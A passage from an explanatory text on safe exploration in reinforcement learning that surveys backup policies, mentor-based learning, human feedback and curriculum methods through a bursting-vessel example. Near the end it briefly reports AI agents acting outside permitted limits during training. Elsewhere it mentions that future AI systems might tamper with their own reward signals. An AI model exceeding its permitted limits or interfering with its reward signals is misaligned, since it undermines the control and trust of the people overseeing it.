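candidates to include a close one with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,600. A vaguer prior makes this much harder. In the formula that Vignola and colleagues use for p, raising B from 1 to 3 with a single state variable makes p about 55 times smaller.

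With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The algorithm also stops after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through safe changes.

In simulated tests, the learner had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. With only 30 candidates, it stayed within the cost limit in both tasks, while a version that planned with the average model exceeded it in both. In the main tests, the learner drew its candidates by a faster method that the proof doesn't cover. For the cart, it also needed data collected beforehand.

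Vignola and colleagues then used a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, losing the theoretical guarantees. They trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre driving policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the car improved on that policy and kept its collision cost within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

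### A cliff with no slope before it

All the gauge-based methods need the safety quantity to change before the harm occurs. Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety quantity, one that can jump, as an example where this fails.

Suppose the vessel is made of a brittle material and the gauge reads 40 at every temperature up to 90 °C, then 101 at 100 °C. A bound that holds everywhere has to be at least 61, but 40 + 61 exceeds 100, so the learner can't leave 60 °C. A bound of 60 or less allows the harmless steps, but it also allows the fatal step from 90 °C to 100 °C, because the gauge reads the same at 90 °C as at 60 °C.

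The original vessel, without a gauge, is one such case. If the learner used its reward as the safety quantity, it would see rewards of 7, 8 and 9 and then a drop of 1,009 points. A bound large enough to allow for that drop would rule out every move at the start.

Smaller steps help only if the strain rises gradually. If it rises evenly from 83 to 101 between 90 and 100 °C, a learner that moves one degree at a time and assumes the strain rises by at most 2 per degree can go as far as 99 °C. Smaller steps don't help with the brittle vessel, because the jump is still 61 however small the steps are.

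### A safe region behind a dangerous one

Suppose a relief mechanism brought the strain back down to 70 at 110 °C. A learner that moves in steps of 10 degrees would have to pass through 100 °C to get there. A learner that could jump straight to 110 °C would still have no grounds for doing so, because with a bound of 20 the strain there could be as high as 83 + 40 = 123.

The guarantees do not cover such regions. SafeMDP's guarantee covers only states the learner can reach through safe states, and Vignola and colleagues compare their final policy only with policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. A better policy may exist outside these limits, and the learner can meet its guarantee without finding it. A smaller safety margin can sometimes connect two regions that a larger one separates.

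Roderick and colleagues also exclude "safe islands", regions that a learner could enter but not safely leave. The learner in their grid world could still move between islands because some of its actions jumped across the gaps. It could test a jump where it was already safe and use the result to judge similar jumps elsewhere. The vessel learner has no such action. However often it compares "up" at 90 °C with "up" at 60 °C, it can only confirm that "up" from 90 °C leads to 100 °C.

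## Starting from behaviour known to be safe

An engineer who knows nothing about how steel fails may still know a safe way to run the vessel. Suppose the plant's operators have always heated it to 80 °C and held it there, pressing "down" if it reached 90 °C, and no vessel has burst. This policy is also a prior, although it contains no model of the vessel and no information about 100 °C. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 7 + 0.9 × 80 = 79 points, against 87.1 for the best policy. A learner that copies the operators starts out safe and can gain about 8 more points by exploring.

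### A way back from critical states

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using such a policy to bring the learner back when it has explored too far. They classify transitions and states by what can still go wrong:

| Term | Meaning | In the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal transition | The reward is below a threshold τ | "Up" at 90 °C |
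| Supercritical state | No policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow | None, unless the reaction heats itself |
| Critical state | Not supercritical, but at least one action is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state | 90 °C |
| Safe state | Neither critical nor supercritical | 0 to 80 °C |

An action is critical if it can lead to a critical state, as "up" at 80 °C does. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states and returns the system from every critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal steps. By this definition the vessel's best policy isn't safe, because it heats the vessel to 90 °C and keeps it there. The operators' policy is safe, so it can serve as a backup policy, one known in advance to bring the system back to safety or keep it there.

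The learner also needs a safety function. For each action, this function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took the action and then left control to the backup policy. The learner rules out any action whose estimate is below τ. If it enters an unfamiliar state and can't tell which actions are safe, the backup policy takes over until the learner is back in a familiar area.

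Many plants already have a basic controller that can act as the backup. Where there is none, Hans and colleagues propose learning one from records of the plant. The method maximizes the worst reward still to come instead of the sum of rewards:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\ \min\left[r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'}Q_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

To keep exploration gradual, the learner assigns level 0 to its starting state. Each state it discovers by trying a new action is one level above the state where it tried that action. The learner tries all permitted actions at one level before moving to the next.

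Hans and colleagues tested this on a simulated gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also cause a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. At each step, the learner raises the fuel setting f by 0.05, lowers it by the same amount or keeps it. The new setting f′ determines the new humming h′ and the reward:

$$h'=\max\left(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\right),\qquad r=4f'^2-\left(\frac{h'-f'/5}{5}\right)^2$$

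A reward below −1 is fatal. At a fuel setting of 0.95 and a humming level of 0.5, the reward is 3.6, about three times what the best policy earns on average. But a fatal outcome is already unavoidable, because even if the learner cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8 on the seventh step and the reward falls to −1.06.

In the first experiment, the backup policy raised the fuel setting when it was 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. On its own, this policy earns a reward of about 0.73 per step. In the second, the learner got its backup policy from a teacher's record of only 324 steps. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, but the second explored a smaller area because the weaker backup made the learner reject actions earlier than necessary. Hans and colleagues used the data from these experiments to compute policies that earned between 1.132 and the optimum of 1.166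 per step.

The vessel is harder, because the learner has to build its safety function from experience. The lowest rewards after "up" at 60, 70 and 80 °C, followed by the operators' policy, are 7, 8 and 8 respectively. The learner could not predict from these rewards that "up" at 90 °C leads to −1,000, so it would allow that action.

### Handing back control in unfamiliar states

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, treat unfamiliarity itself as the risk, so their learner needs no examples of failure. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, first imitates a teacher, here an automatic controller that is safe but far from optimal. The learner stores states together with the teacher's actions in them. For a new state s, the risk is

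$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where d measures the distance to each stored state sⱼ, and θ is the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher is in control. If the risk is 0, the learner repeats the action stored for the nearest state. If it is 1, the teacher acts and the learner stores what it did.

Even plain imitation can fail without this handover. In a simulated helicopter task, a learner that only stored 600,000 of the teacher's actions kept crashing because small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any in the record. With the handover, the learner needed fewer than 50,000 stored actions to hover without crashing.

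In the second stage, the learner looks for improvements by adding normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to the stored actions. If the noise leads the learner into an unfamiliar state, the teacher takes over until the learner reaches a familiar one. The learner adopts a changed action only if the result was better than expected and the total reward of the run came within 5 per cent of the best so far.

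The designer chooses the level of risk through σ. In a simulated car-parking task, García and Fernández averaged ten repetitions of 500 trials each:

| Noise σ | Collisions in 500 trials | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No improvement on the imitated policy |
| 0.0009 | 0 | Slight improvement |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | The highest |
| 0.9 | Far more | Lower again |

The teacher drove the long way round an obstacle. With σ at 0.09, the learner found a shorter route on the other side and eventually dropped the teacher's route from its memory.

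The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. At the setting that earned the most reward, the learner failed 243 times in 12,000 trials, 126 of them in the first 4,000. Failures became rarer because the learner was rewarded for keeping the pole upright, which also kept the pole further from falling. In the helicopter task and in a simulation of running a company, cautious settings caused no crashes or bankruptcies but earned little reward. The learner found near-optimal policies only at settings that caused some failures.

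A vessel learner taught by the operators would start out familiar with 60, 70 and 80 °C. Suppose it tries "up" at 80 °C. It reaches 90 °C, which is unfamiliar, and the operators' policy brings it back down. The visit earned a reward of 9, so the learner adds 90 °C to its familiar states. The next time it experiments at 90 °C, it may press "up" again, and the teacher would take over only at 100 °C, one step too late. García and Fernández acknowledge that their method can't prevent all failures if the familiar region borders directly on failure, and that it is completely safe only if the learner stops after the imitation stage.

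### A prior policy with a cost budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) bases the handover on predicted harm instead of familiarity. Its algorithm, SOOPER, must keep the expected discounted cost of every episode within a limit d.

SOOPER starts with a set of plausible models of the dynamics and a prior policy that stays within d under all of them. This policy may be poor at the task. An engineer can train it in a simulator with a known maximum error, or on recorded data with a penalty for leaving the recorded situations. The proof also assumes a bound on the policy's cost from every state, including states it would not normally visit, as well as normally distributed noise and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. SafeOpt requires a similar norm bound, which engineers rarely know.

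Before each real step, the learner proposes an action aₜ from its current policy and carries it out only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Otherwise, the prior policy acts. Here c_<t is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and Q_c is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. The learner calculates Q_c with its average model and, wherever that model is uncertain, adds a penalty large enough to cover the worst plausible model. Suppose d is 5, the discounted cost so far is 3 and γᵗ is 0.9. An action with a predicted cost of 2 is allowed, because the total is 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. An action with a predicted cost of 2.5 would bring the total to 5.25, so the prior policy acts instead.

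Suppose the learner controlling the vessel knows that 100 °C is harmful but not whether "up" adds 10 or 20 degrees. At 80 °C, the pessimistic prediction for "up" includes a burst, so the operators' policy takes over and holds the temperature. Once readings from lower temperatures have shown that "up" adds 10 degrees, the learner may go to 90 °C, but "up" stays blocked there because it would bring the vessel to 100 °C.

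The learner is pessimistic only when it acts on the real system. When it plans in its own model, it is optimistic and can try dangerous actions without harm. It looks for the policy

$$\pi_n\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right)\right]$$

The term σₙ measures the model's uncertainty, so the learner gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is most uncertain. One weight encourages exploration among policies that are already safe, and the other encourages collecting data that expands the set of safe policies. The reward r̃ is the ordinary reward until the learner proposes an action that would trigger the prior policy. The simulated run then ends, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. The learner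 therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy where it can safely get more reward itself.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the cost limit. They also bound the regret over N episodes:

$$R(N)\le\mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}_{N\log N}\sqrt N\right)$$

Γ is the most that can be learned about the dynamics from the data. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero, because the learner needs the prior policy less often as the model improves. Guarantees for comparable earlier methods covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor rewards during learning.

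The experiments used a group of neural networks as the model and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then let the learner continue under the true ones. They used five random seeds to compare SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, and its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole using camera images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

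The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator. Across five repetitions, the car's final reward was roughly twice that of the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

But SOOPER limits only the average cost, so a vessel could still burst. It also relies on a reset after every episode. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states and learning without resets as open problems. A learner with only one vessel would need solutions to both.

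### How much recorded behaviour is enough

A learner that gets its safe behaviour from recorded runs depends on how many runs there are and what they contain. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* with simulated robots that had to steer around a block or through a narrow passage. The learner used the recorded runs to estimate a safe set, then explored within it.

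In the simplest task, the learner earned no reward with fewer than 125 recorded runs. In the narrow passage, it needed at least 50. In a third task, where the learner controlled acceleration and couldn't observe its speed, no number of runs led to a reliable policy. With too few records, the learner often failed to reach the goal, and each failure shrank its estimated safe set until it classified every move as unsafe and stayed at the start.

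Quessy and colleagues therefore had the learner delete its last 25 episodes from memory if they had gone badly, a method they call optimistic forgetting. The learner then needed only 25 recorded runs for the simplest task, and it reached the goal in the third task with 125. But their learning curves plot reward, so they don't show how many collisions the bolder exploration caused. Forgetting bad episodes is also risky if they contain the only evidence of a real danger.

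The variety of the runs matters as well as their number. In another test, Quessy and colleagues gave the learner 200 runs from either hand-designed controllers or a program that had practised varied movements for 4 million steps. The learner progressed faster at first with the controllers' runs, but with the varied runs it had a larger safe set after 50 episodes of its own and a better idea of where it could fail.

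Half of the 200 runs in each set were designed to violate the constraint, because the learner needed them to find the edge of the safe set. For the vessel, 100 such runs would mean 100 burst vessels. The operators' records contain no bursts, so the learner can use them to learn safe behaviour but not to find the edge of the safe set.

### Withdrawal as a built-in policy

Animals and people are born with some protective behaviour, such as pulling away from things that hurt. Psychologists call a response Pavlovian if a cue triggers it whether or not it pays off. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, model withdrawal as a separate system that influences ordinary reward learning. In simplified form, the tendency to take an action is

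$$(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,P(s,a)$$

Q is the learned value of the action. P favours withdrawal more strongly the more pain the learner expects in state s. The weight ω is high when recent outcomes have been surprising and falls as they become predictable.

In a simulated grid with painful cells, fixing ω at 0.5 reduced the pain the learner accumulated over 1,000 episodes, but the learner took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9, it lost track of the goal and did worse on both measures. With the flexible weight, it was almost as safe as at 0.5 and reached the goal much faster.

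Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a participant had 2.5 seconds to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back, and the wrong choice could lead to a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the chance of a shock in the first half of the experiment was 50 per cent whatever the participant did. In the second half, the correct response prevented a shock 80 per cent of the time.

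The researchers measured choices and reaction times. Participants received 89 shocks on average, fewer than the 120 expected by chance. Direct comparisons of their behaviour showed no statistically significant withdrawal bias. The evidence for flexible caution is that a model with a changing ω fit the data better than one with a fixed ω. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so the experiment didn't test whether caution returns when outcomes become uncertain again. In *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) calls the experiment "a basic test". Mahajan and colleagues also concede that ordinary reward learning with a greater sensitivity to punishment might explain similar behaviour.

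In this model, only the withdrawal response is innate. The learner has to find out from experience which states are painful. If its expectation of pain starts at zero, the first dangerous state doesn't trigger withdrawal. A learner controlling the vessel's temperature, with a built-in tendency to press "down" when afraid, would still raise it to 100 °C because it would receive no penalty on the way up. It would need some fear of unfamiliar states from the start. Mahajan and colleagues point to evidence of such a mechanism in mice, where part of the brain drives them to avoid new and threatening things.

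### Where a safe policy stops helping

A policy is safe only under the conditions for which someone designed or tested it. In the car-parking task, the imitated policy caused no collisions when the steering noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When García and Fernández raised the steering noise to 0.3 and set the learner's own exploration noise to zero, the car kept hitting the wall. In the vessel, the operators' rule of pressing "down" at 90 °C works only if the cooling takes effect at once. If a worn valve delays the cooling by one step and the temperature keeps rising, the vessel bursts even when the operators follow the rule.

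The helicopter learner still found a near-optimal policy when its teacher crashed occasionally, although it crashed more often at first. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every episode, the learner improved somewhat but stopped improving while its policy was still poor.

Staying with a safe policy also has a drawback, because the learner never finds out whether its caution is necessary. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics* describes an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They did so less often as the task went on and when the reward was high, but they were still often avoiding the cue at the end, although nothing unpleasant had happened in 324 trials. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a similar process may prolong chronic pain, because a person who avoids moving can't discover that movement has stopped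 hurting.

A vessel learner that always follows the operators' policy likewise stays at 79 points. It can't tell from their records whether its vessel is the weaker one of world A or the stronger one of world B. To go beyond the policy, PI-SRL accepts some failures, while SOOPER relies on a model that predicts the outcomes of untried actions from those of tried ones. If neither is acceptable, the learner has to ask someone who knows the vessel.

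## Learning about danger from someone who already knows it

An engineer who has run the same kind of vessel can tell the learner to press "hold" at 90 °C, so the learner avoids the burst without ever having seen one. With such a mentor, a person or system that already acts safely and answers questions, the learner can avoid the problem described in the two-worlds argument. But it still has to decide when to ask. If it asks at every step, it is safe but never becomes independent, and if it asks too seldom, it may not ask at 90 °C.

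### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell work out how seldom a learner can afford to ask in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step t, their learner observes a situation xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do there. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The learner should maximize the product

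$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

which is its probability of getting through all T steps. With a sum, 999 safe steps and one certain catastrophe would score 999 out of 1,000. With a product, they score zero.

The learner never sees these payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of its own, so a learner that survives with probability 0.90 where the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 has a regret of about 0.095.

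As the planned run gets longer, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question should shrink to zero. The usual goal, a shrinking average regret per step, would still allow any number of catastrophes.

The learner must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

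Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. Taking the mentor's action from another situation x′ when in x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably is too.

### Why a mentor alone is not enough

A learner can fail even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 for any algorithm that asks its mentor questions at a rate that shrinks to zero.

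The proof uses situations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into f equal sections. There are two actions, and a separate coin toss decides which one is right in each section. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, with an average risk of L/(4f). An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so in sections without an answer the learner has to guess and is wrong about half the time. If most sections have no answer, its regret is roughly

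$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4f}=\frac{LT}{8f}$$

With Q questions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell set f to √(QT), which leaves most sections without an answer but still lets the risks add up. Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks √T questions:

| Steps | Questions | Sections | Average risk of a wrong action | Chance of surviving the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1 in 126,000 | 2% |
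| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000,000 | 4 in a million |

Each mistake is nearly harmless, but in the last row the learner makes about 50 million of them.

### Mentors who follow a learnable rule

The coin tosses make the mentor's policy as complicated as possible. A real mentor is more likely to follow a simpler rule, such as "up below a certain temperature, hold from there on". Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class meets one of two conditions:

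- Its Littlestone dimension is finite. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner, if the learner finds out the right answer after each guess. For the threshold rule and the ten temperatures from 0 to 90 °C, it is 3, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds.
- Its VC dimension is finite, and the situations aren't too concentrated in one small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. For the threshold rule it is 1, because no threshold gives "hold" at 60 and "up" at 70. Without the limit on concentration, an opponent could keep choosing temperatures in the narrowing gap between a known "up" and a known "hold", and so force endless mistakes on a continuous scale.

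The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The learner replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. At most steps, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes the action that the policy proposes.
3. At a few randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor first. It lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer and uses a policy that fits it best.
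4. Before it acts, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which a stored answer from the mentor matches the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor, copies the action and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the risk of each mistake. With n measured variables, the total regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). Without local generalization, the guarantee fails even for a class with a finite VC dimension.

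In the vessel example, suppose the learner treats a situation as familiar only if it is less than 10 degrees from an earlier one. It then asks the mentor at 60, 70, 80 and 90 °C, and the mentor answers "up" three times and then "hold". If a policy on the list later proposes "up" at 90 °C, the learner asks again, because the nearest "up" answer was at 80 °C, 10 degrees away. This works even for the brittle vessel whose strain gauge gives no warning. But with a limit of 15 degrees, the learner could apply the "up" from 80 °C at 90 °C and burst the vessel.

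The algorithm sets this limit from the planned length of the run, with stricter limits for longer runs. It doesn't need to know L. But the guarantee applies only to runs that are long enough for the true L, and a learner that doesn't know L can't tell whether its run is long enough.

This learner needs only a measure of how similar two situations are, whereas Mentee, the mentored agent of Cohen, Catt and Hutter, needs beliefs about possible environments. The learner's safety still depends on the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use the learner if no such mentor exists.

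### From survival to reward

A learner that holds at 60 °C forever avoids catastrophe but earns only 6 points a step. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to cover reward in environments with irreversible errors, no resets and infinitely many states. They measure regret as the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus what the learner earns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mentor goes to Heaven while the learner goes to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

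The proof splits the regret into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[r(s^m_t,m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,m(s_t))\right]}_{\text{worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[r(s_t,m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

Here sₜ is the learner's state and sᵐₜ is the state the mentor would have reached. The first part measures how much worse the learner's states are, and the second measures how much worse its actions are in those states.

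The learner never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what they represent. The guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every payoff that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. If the learner's total regret for such payoffs is at most R, the learner loses at most (T + 1)R in reward over T steps. R approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too.

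The learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor always stops at 80 °C, the learner may never earn the extra point per step at 90 °C. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's earlier algorithm can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, but the algorithm assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

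The number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. Leaving out constants, the share of steps with a question is T to the power −1/(2n+2):

| Measured variables | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10⁸ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It would have to measure distances between states perfectly, and building the list of policies takes a lot of computation. They expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They describe their learner as starting without prior knowledge of the environment, but it starts with a class of policies, a measure of similarity and access to a mentor.

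### Asking about imagined dangers

Plaut's learner asks about the situation it is in, but a learner can also ask about hypothetical ones, as in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method, called ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on recorded data. It then generates trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains a group of neural networks on the labels to predict rewards, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied. An agent acts on the predicted rewards in the real environment only after this process ends.

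The learner chooses its questions by solving

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\left[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\right]$$

where p(τ) is how likely the model considers trajectory τ, and J measures how useful a label would be. The learner uses four versions of J in turn:

- The networks disagree about the reward, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- The predicted reward is high, which can reveal bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good.
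- The predicted reward is low, which adds examples of unsafe states.
- The trajectory differs from all those the user has labelled so far.

A high λ keeps the questions realistic, while a low λ allows situations the learner has no known way of reaching. The vessel learner could ask about a reading of 100 °C, and a user who knew the vessel would label it unsafe.

One test was a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap far from the starting point used in training. Simulated users gave correct labels. ReQueST learned to recognize all of the unsafe states without visiting any of them during reward learning, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get labels only for states they had visited. They rarely came near the trap in training, so they didn't learn to recognize any unsafe states. In the final test, which started near the trap, their agents failed 75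 per cent of the time.

But in the experiments, the model of the environment was trained mainly on random behaviour, which the paper acknowledges may visit unsafe states, as random presses do in the vessel. The paper suggests using safe demonstrations instead.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used real people to teach an agent about danger. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, seen from its own point of view, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers used the recordings to train a model that predicted future images. Two rounds of feedback took another 10 hours. In each round, a contractor watched short clips of behaviour generated with the model and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, with negative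 values near the edge.

Training with ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, than training a standard learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could avoid falling without any example of a fall because people had marked the area near the edge as bad. It collected two apples on average, while the standard learner collected all three.

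The method works less well when nothing looks dangerous until it is too late. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. In the vessel example, a person might mark 90 °C as bad because it is one press from the burst, but the learner would then stay at 80 °C and lose a point at every step. The person also has to recognize the danger, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may interfere with their own reward signals in harmful ways that people can't recognize.

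### A teacher who steps in before the harm

Sometimes a person can prevent an accident without being able to explain the danger to the learner. For example, a parent may run behind a child's bicycle and catch the child before a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) bases a method called CISR on this idea.

An automatic teacher has several interventions to choose from. Each consists of a set of trigger states Dᵢ and a rule for returning the learner to safety when it enters one of them. The learner is safe throughout training if, for the set D of unsafe states,

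$$D\subseteq D_i\quad\text{and}\quad P(s'\mid s,a)=0\ \text{ for all } s\notin D_i,\ s'\in D$$

The trigger states include the unsafe states and every state from which one action could lead to them. Each rescue counts against a limit on how often the learner may need help. The learner therefore receives a penalty before any harm occurs, whereas a penalty for the burst itself would come only afterward. If the limits on rescues and failures add up to no more than the failure limit of the original task, a policy that meets them also stays within the original limit once the teacher is gone.

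Whoever designs the interventions has to know enough about the danger to place the triggers, but the teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, what the learner's reward is or how the whole environment works. For the vessel, the triggers would have to include 90 °C, because one press of "up" there can cause a burst. The learner would end up holding at 80 °C and never find the best policy. A teacher who could block "up" at 90 °C without moving the learner away would let it hold there.

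In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. Turchetta and colleagues used one intervention that kept the craft inside a narrow funnel above the pad and another with a wider funnel. The figures are averages for ten learners under each kind of teaching:

| Teaching | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
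| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The combined teaching prevented nearly all failures during training and led to almost as many successful landings as training without a teacher. A few failures remained because the interventions couldn't guarantee safety here.

A learner can also pick up bad habits from being rescued. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, one intervention put the learner back where it had been a step earlier. These learners stopped improving before they reached the best results, because they could recover from mistakes that would have ended the task without a teacher. When the teacher sent learners back to the start each time, they didn't explore enough to reach the goal. The best teaching began by moving learners back one step and later switched to sending them back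 to the start. CISR found this sequence by teaching 30 earlier learners and adjusting the interventions.

### What a language model may already know

A language model trains on large amounts of text, including descriptions of other people's accidents, so it may have learned that closed vessels can burst when they overheat and that an operator should look up the limit first. The vessel learner has no such prior. But the model can't determine from general knowledge about vessels whether this one belongs to world A or world B. If the screen shows only "reading 9" and three unnamed buttons, the model can't even infer that it is heating something.

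A language model can also supply warnings for another learner. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model to write a cost function for learners whose records contain few violations. The model receives a description of the safety requirement and the learner's observations, then writes a program that labels each observation safe or unsafe. It is instructed to be "a little more conservative" and allowed to label situations close to a violation unsafe too. For the vessel, such a program could label 90 and 100 °C unsafe before any burst. But somebody has to describe the requirement first, so the model mainly turns a known danger into a signal that the learner can use.

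*VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a model that interprets both images and text to guide a learner in driving tasks. In every reported task, the safety cost was lower than for the same learner under a cost constraint but without this guidance. It fell by 13 per cent on a four-lane road, from 21.59 to 18.75, and by 9 per cent in a navigation task, from 46.39 to 42.12.

Prior knowledge can also help a language-model agent learn from very few warnings. Gallego tested this in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), using five of the grid worlds by Leike and colleagues and five similar situations described in text. The agent couldn't see the performance function and received only a one-bit signal at each step showing whether its action had been unsafe. After each round, it wrote down rules for its own behaviour, such as that entering a certain kind of cell from the north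 is dangerous. It found safe behaviour within 5 to 15 episodes.

Learning a rule from warnings is a large improvement over an optimistic tabular learner, which needs a separate accident for every dangerous entry in its table. But each warning comes after an unsafe action, so if the first unsafe action bursts the only vessel, the agent never gets to use its rule. Pretraining prevents that first accident only if the agent recognizes the danger from what it has read, or knows enough to ask before acting.

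### Knowing a limit and respecting it

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their AI agents had acted outside permitted limits during training or testing. These reports alone don't show that the agents were exploring or that they didn't know about the limits.

A learner can know that a limit exists without being disposed to respect it. Suppose one vessel learner doesn't know that the vessel bursts at 100 °C, while another knows this but receives a reward of 10 for reaching 100 °C and no penalty for the burst. Both may press "up" at 90 °C. A mentor's warning could stop the first learner, but the second would learn nothing new from it. To stop the second, the designer would have to change its goal or block the button.

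## How a setpoint controller works without labels of good and bad

A household thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a mentor, a penalty or any record of past accidents. An engineer could fit the vessel with a similar device, set it to 60 °C and do without a learner altogether. Such a controller repeats three steps:

1. It measures the temperature.
2. It subtracts the measurement from the setpoint. The difference is the error.
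3. It acts to bring the error towards zero.

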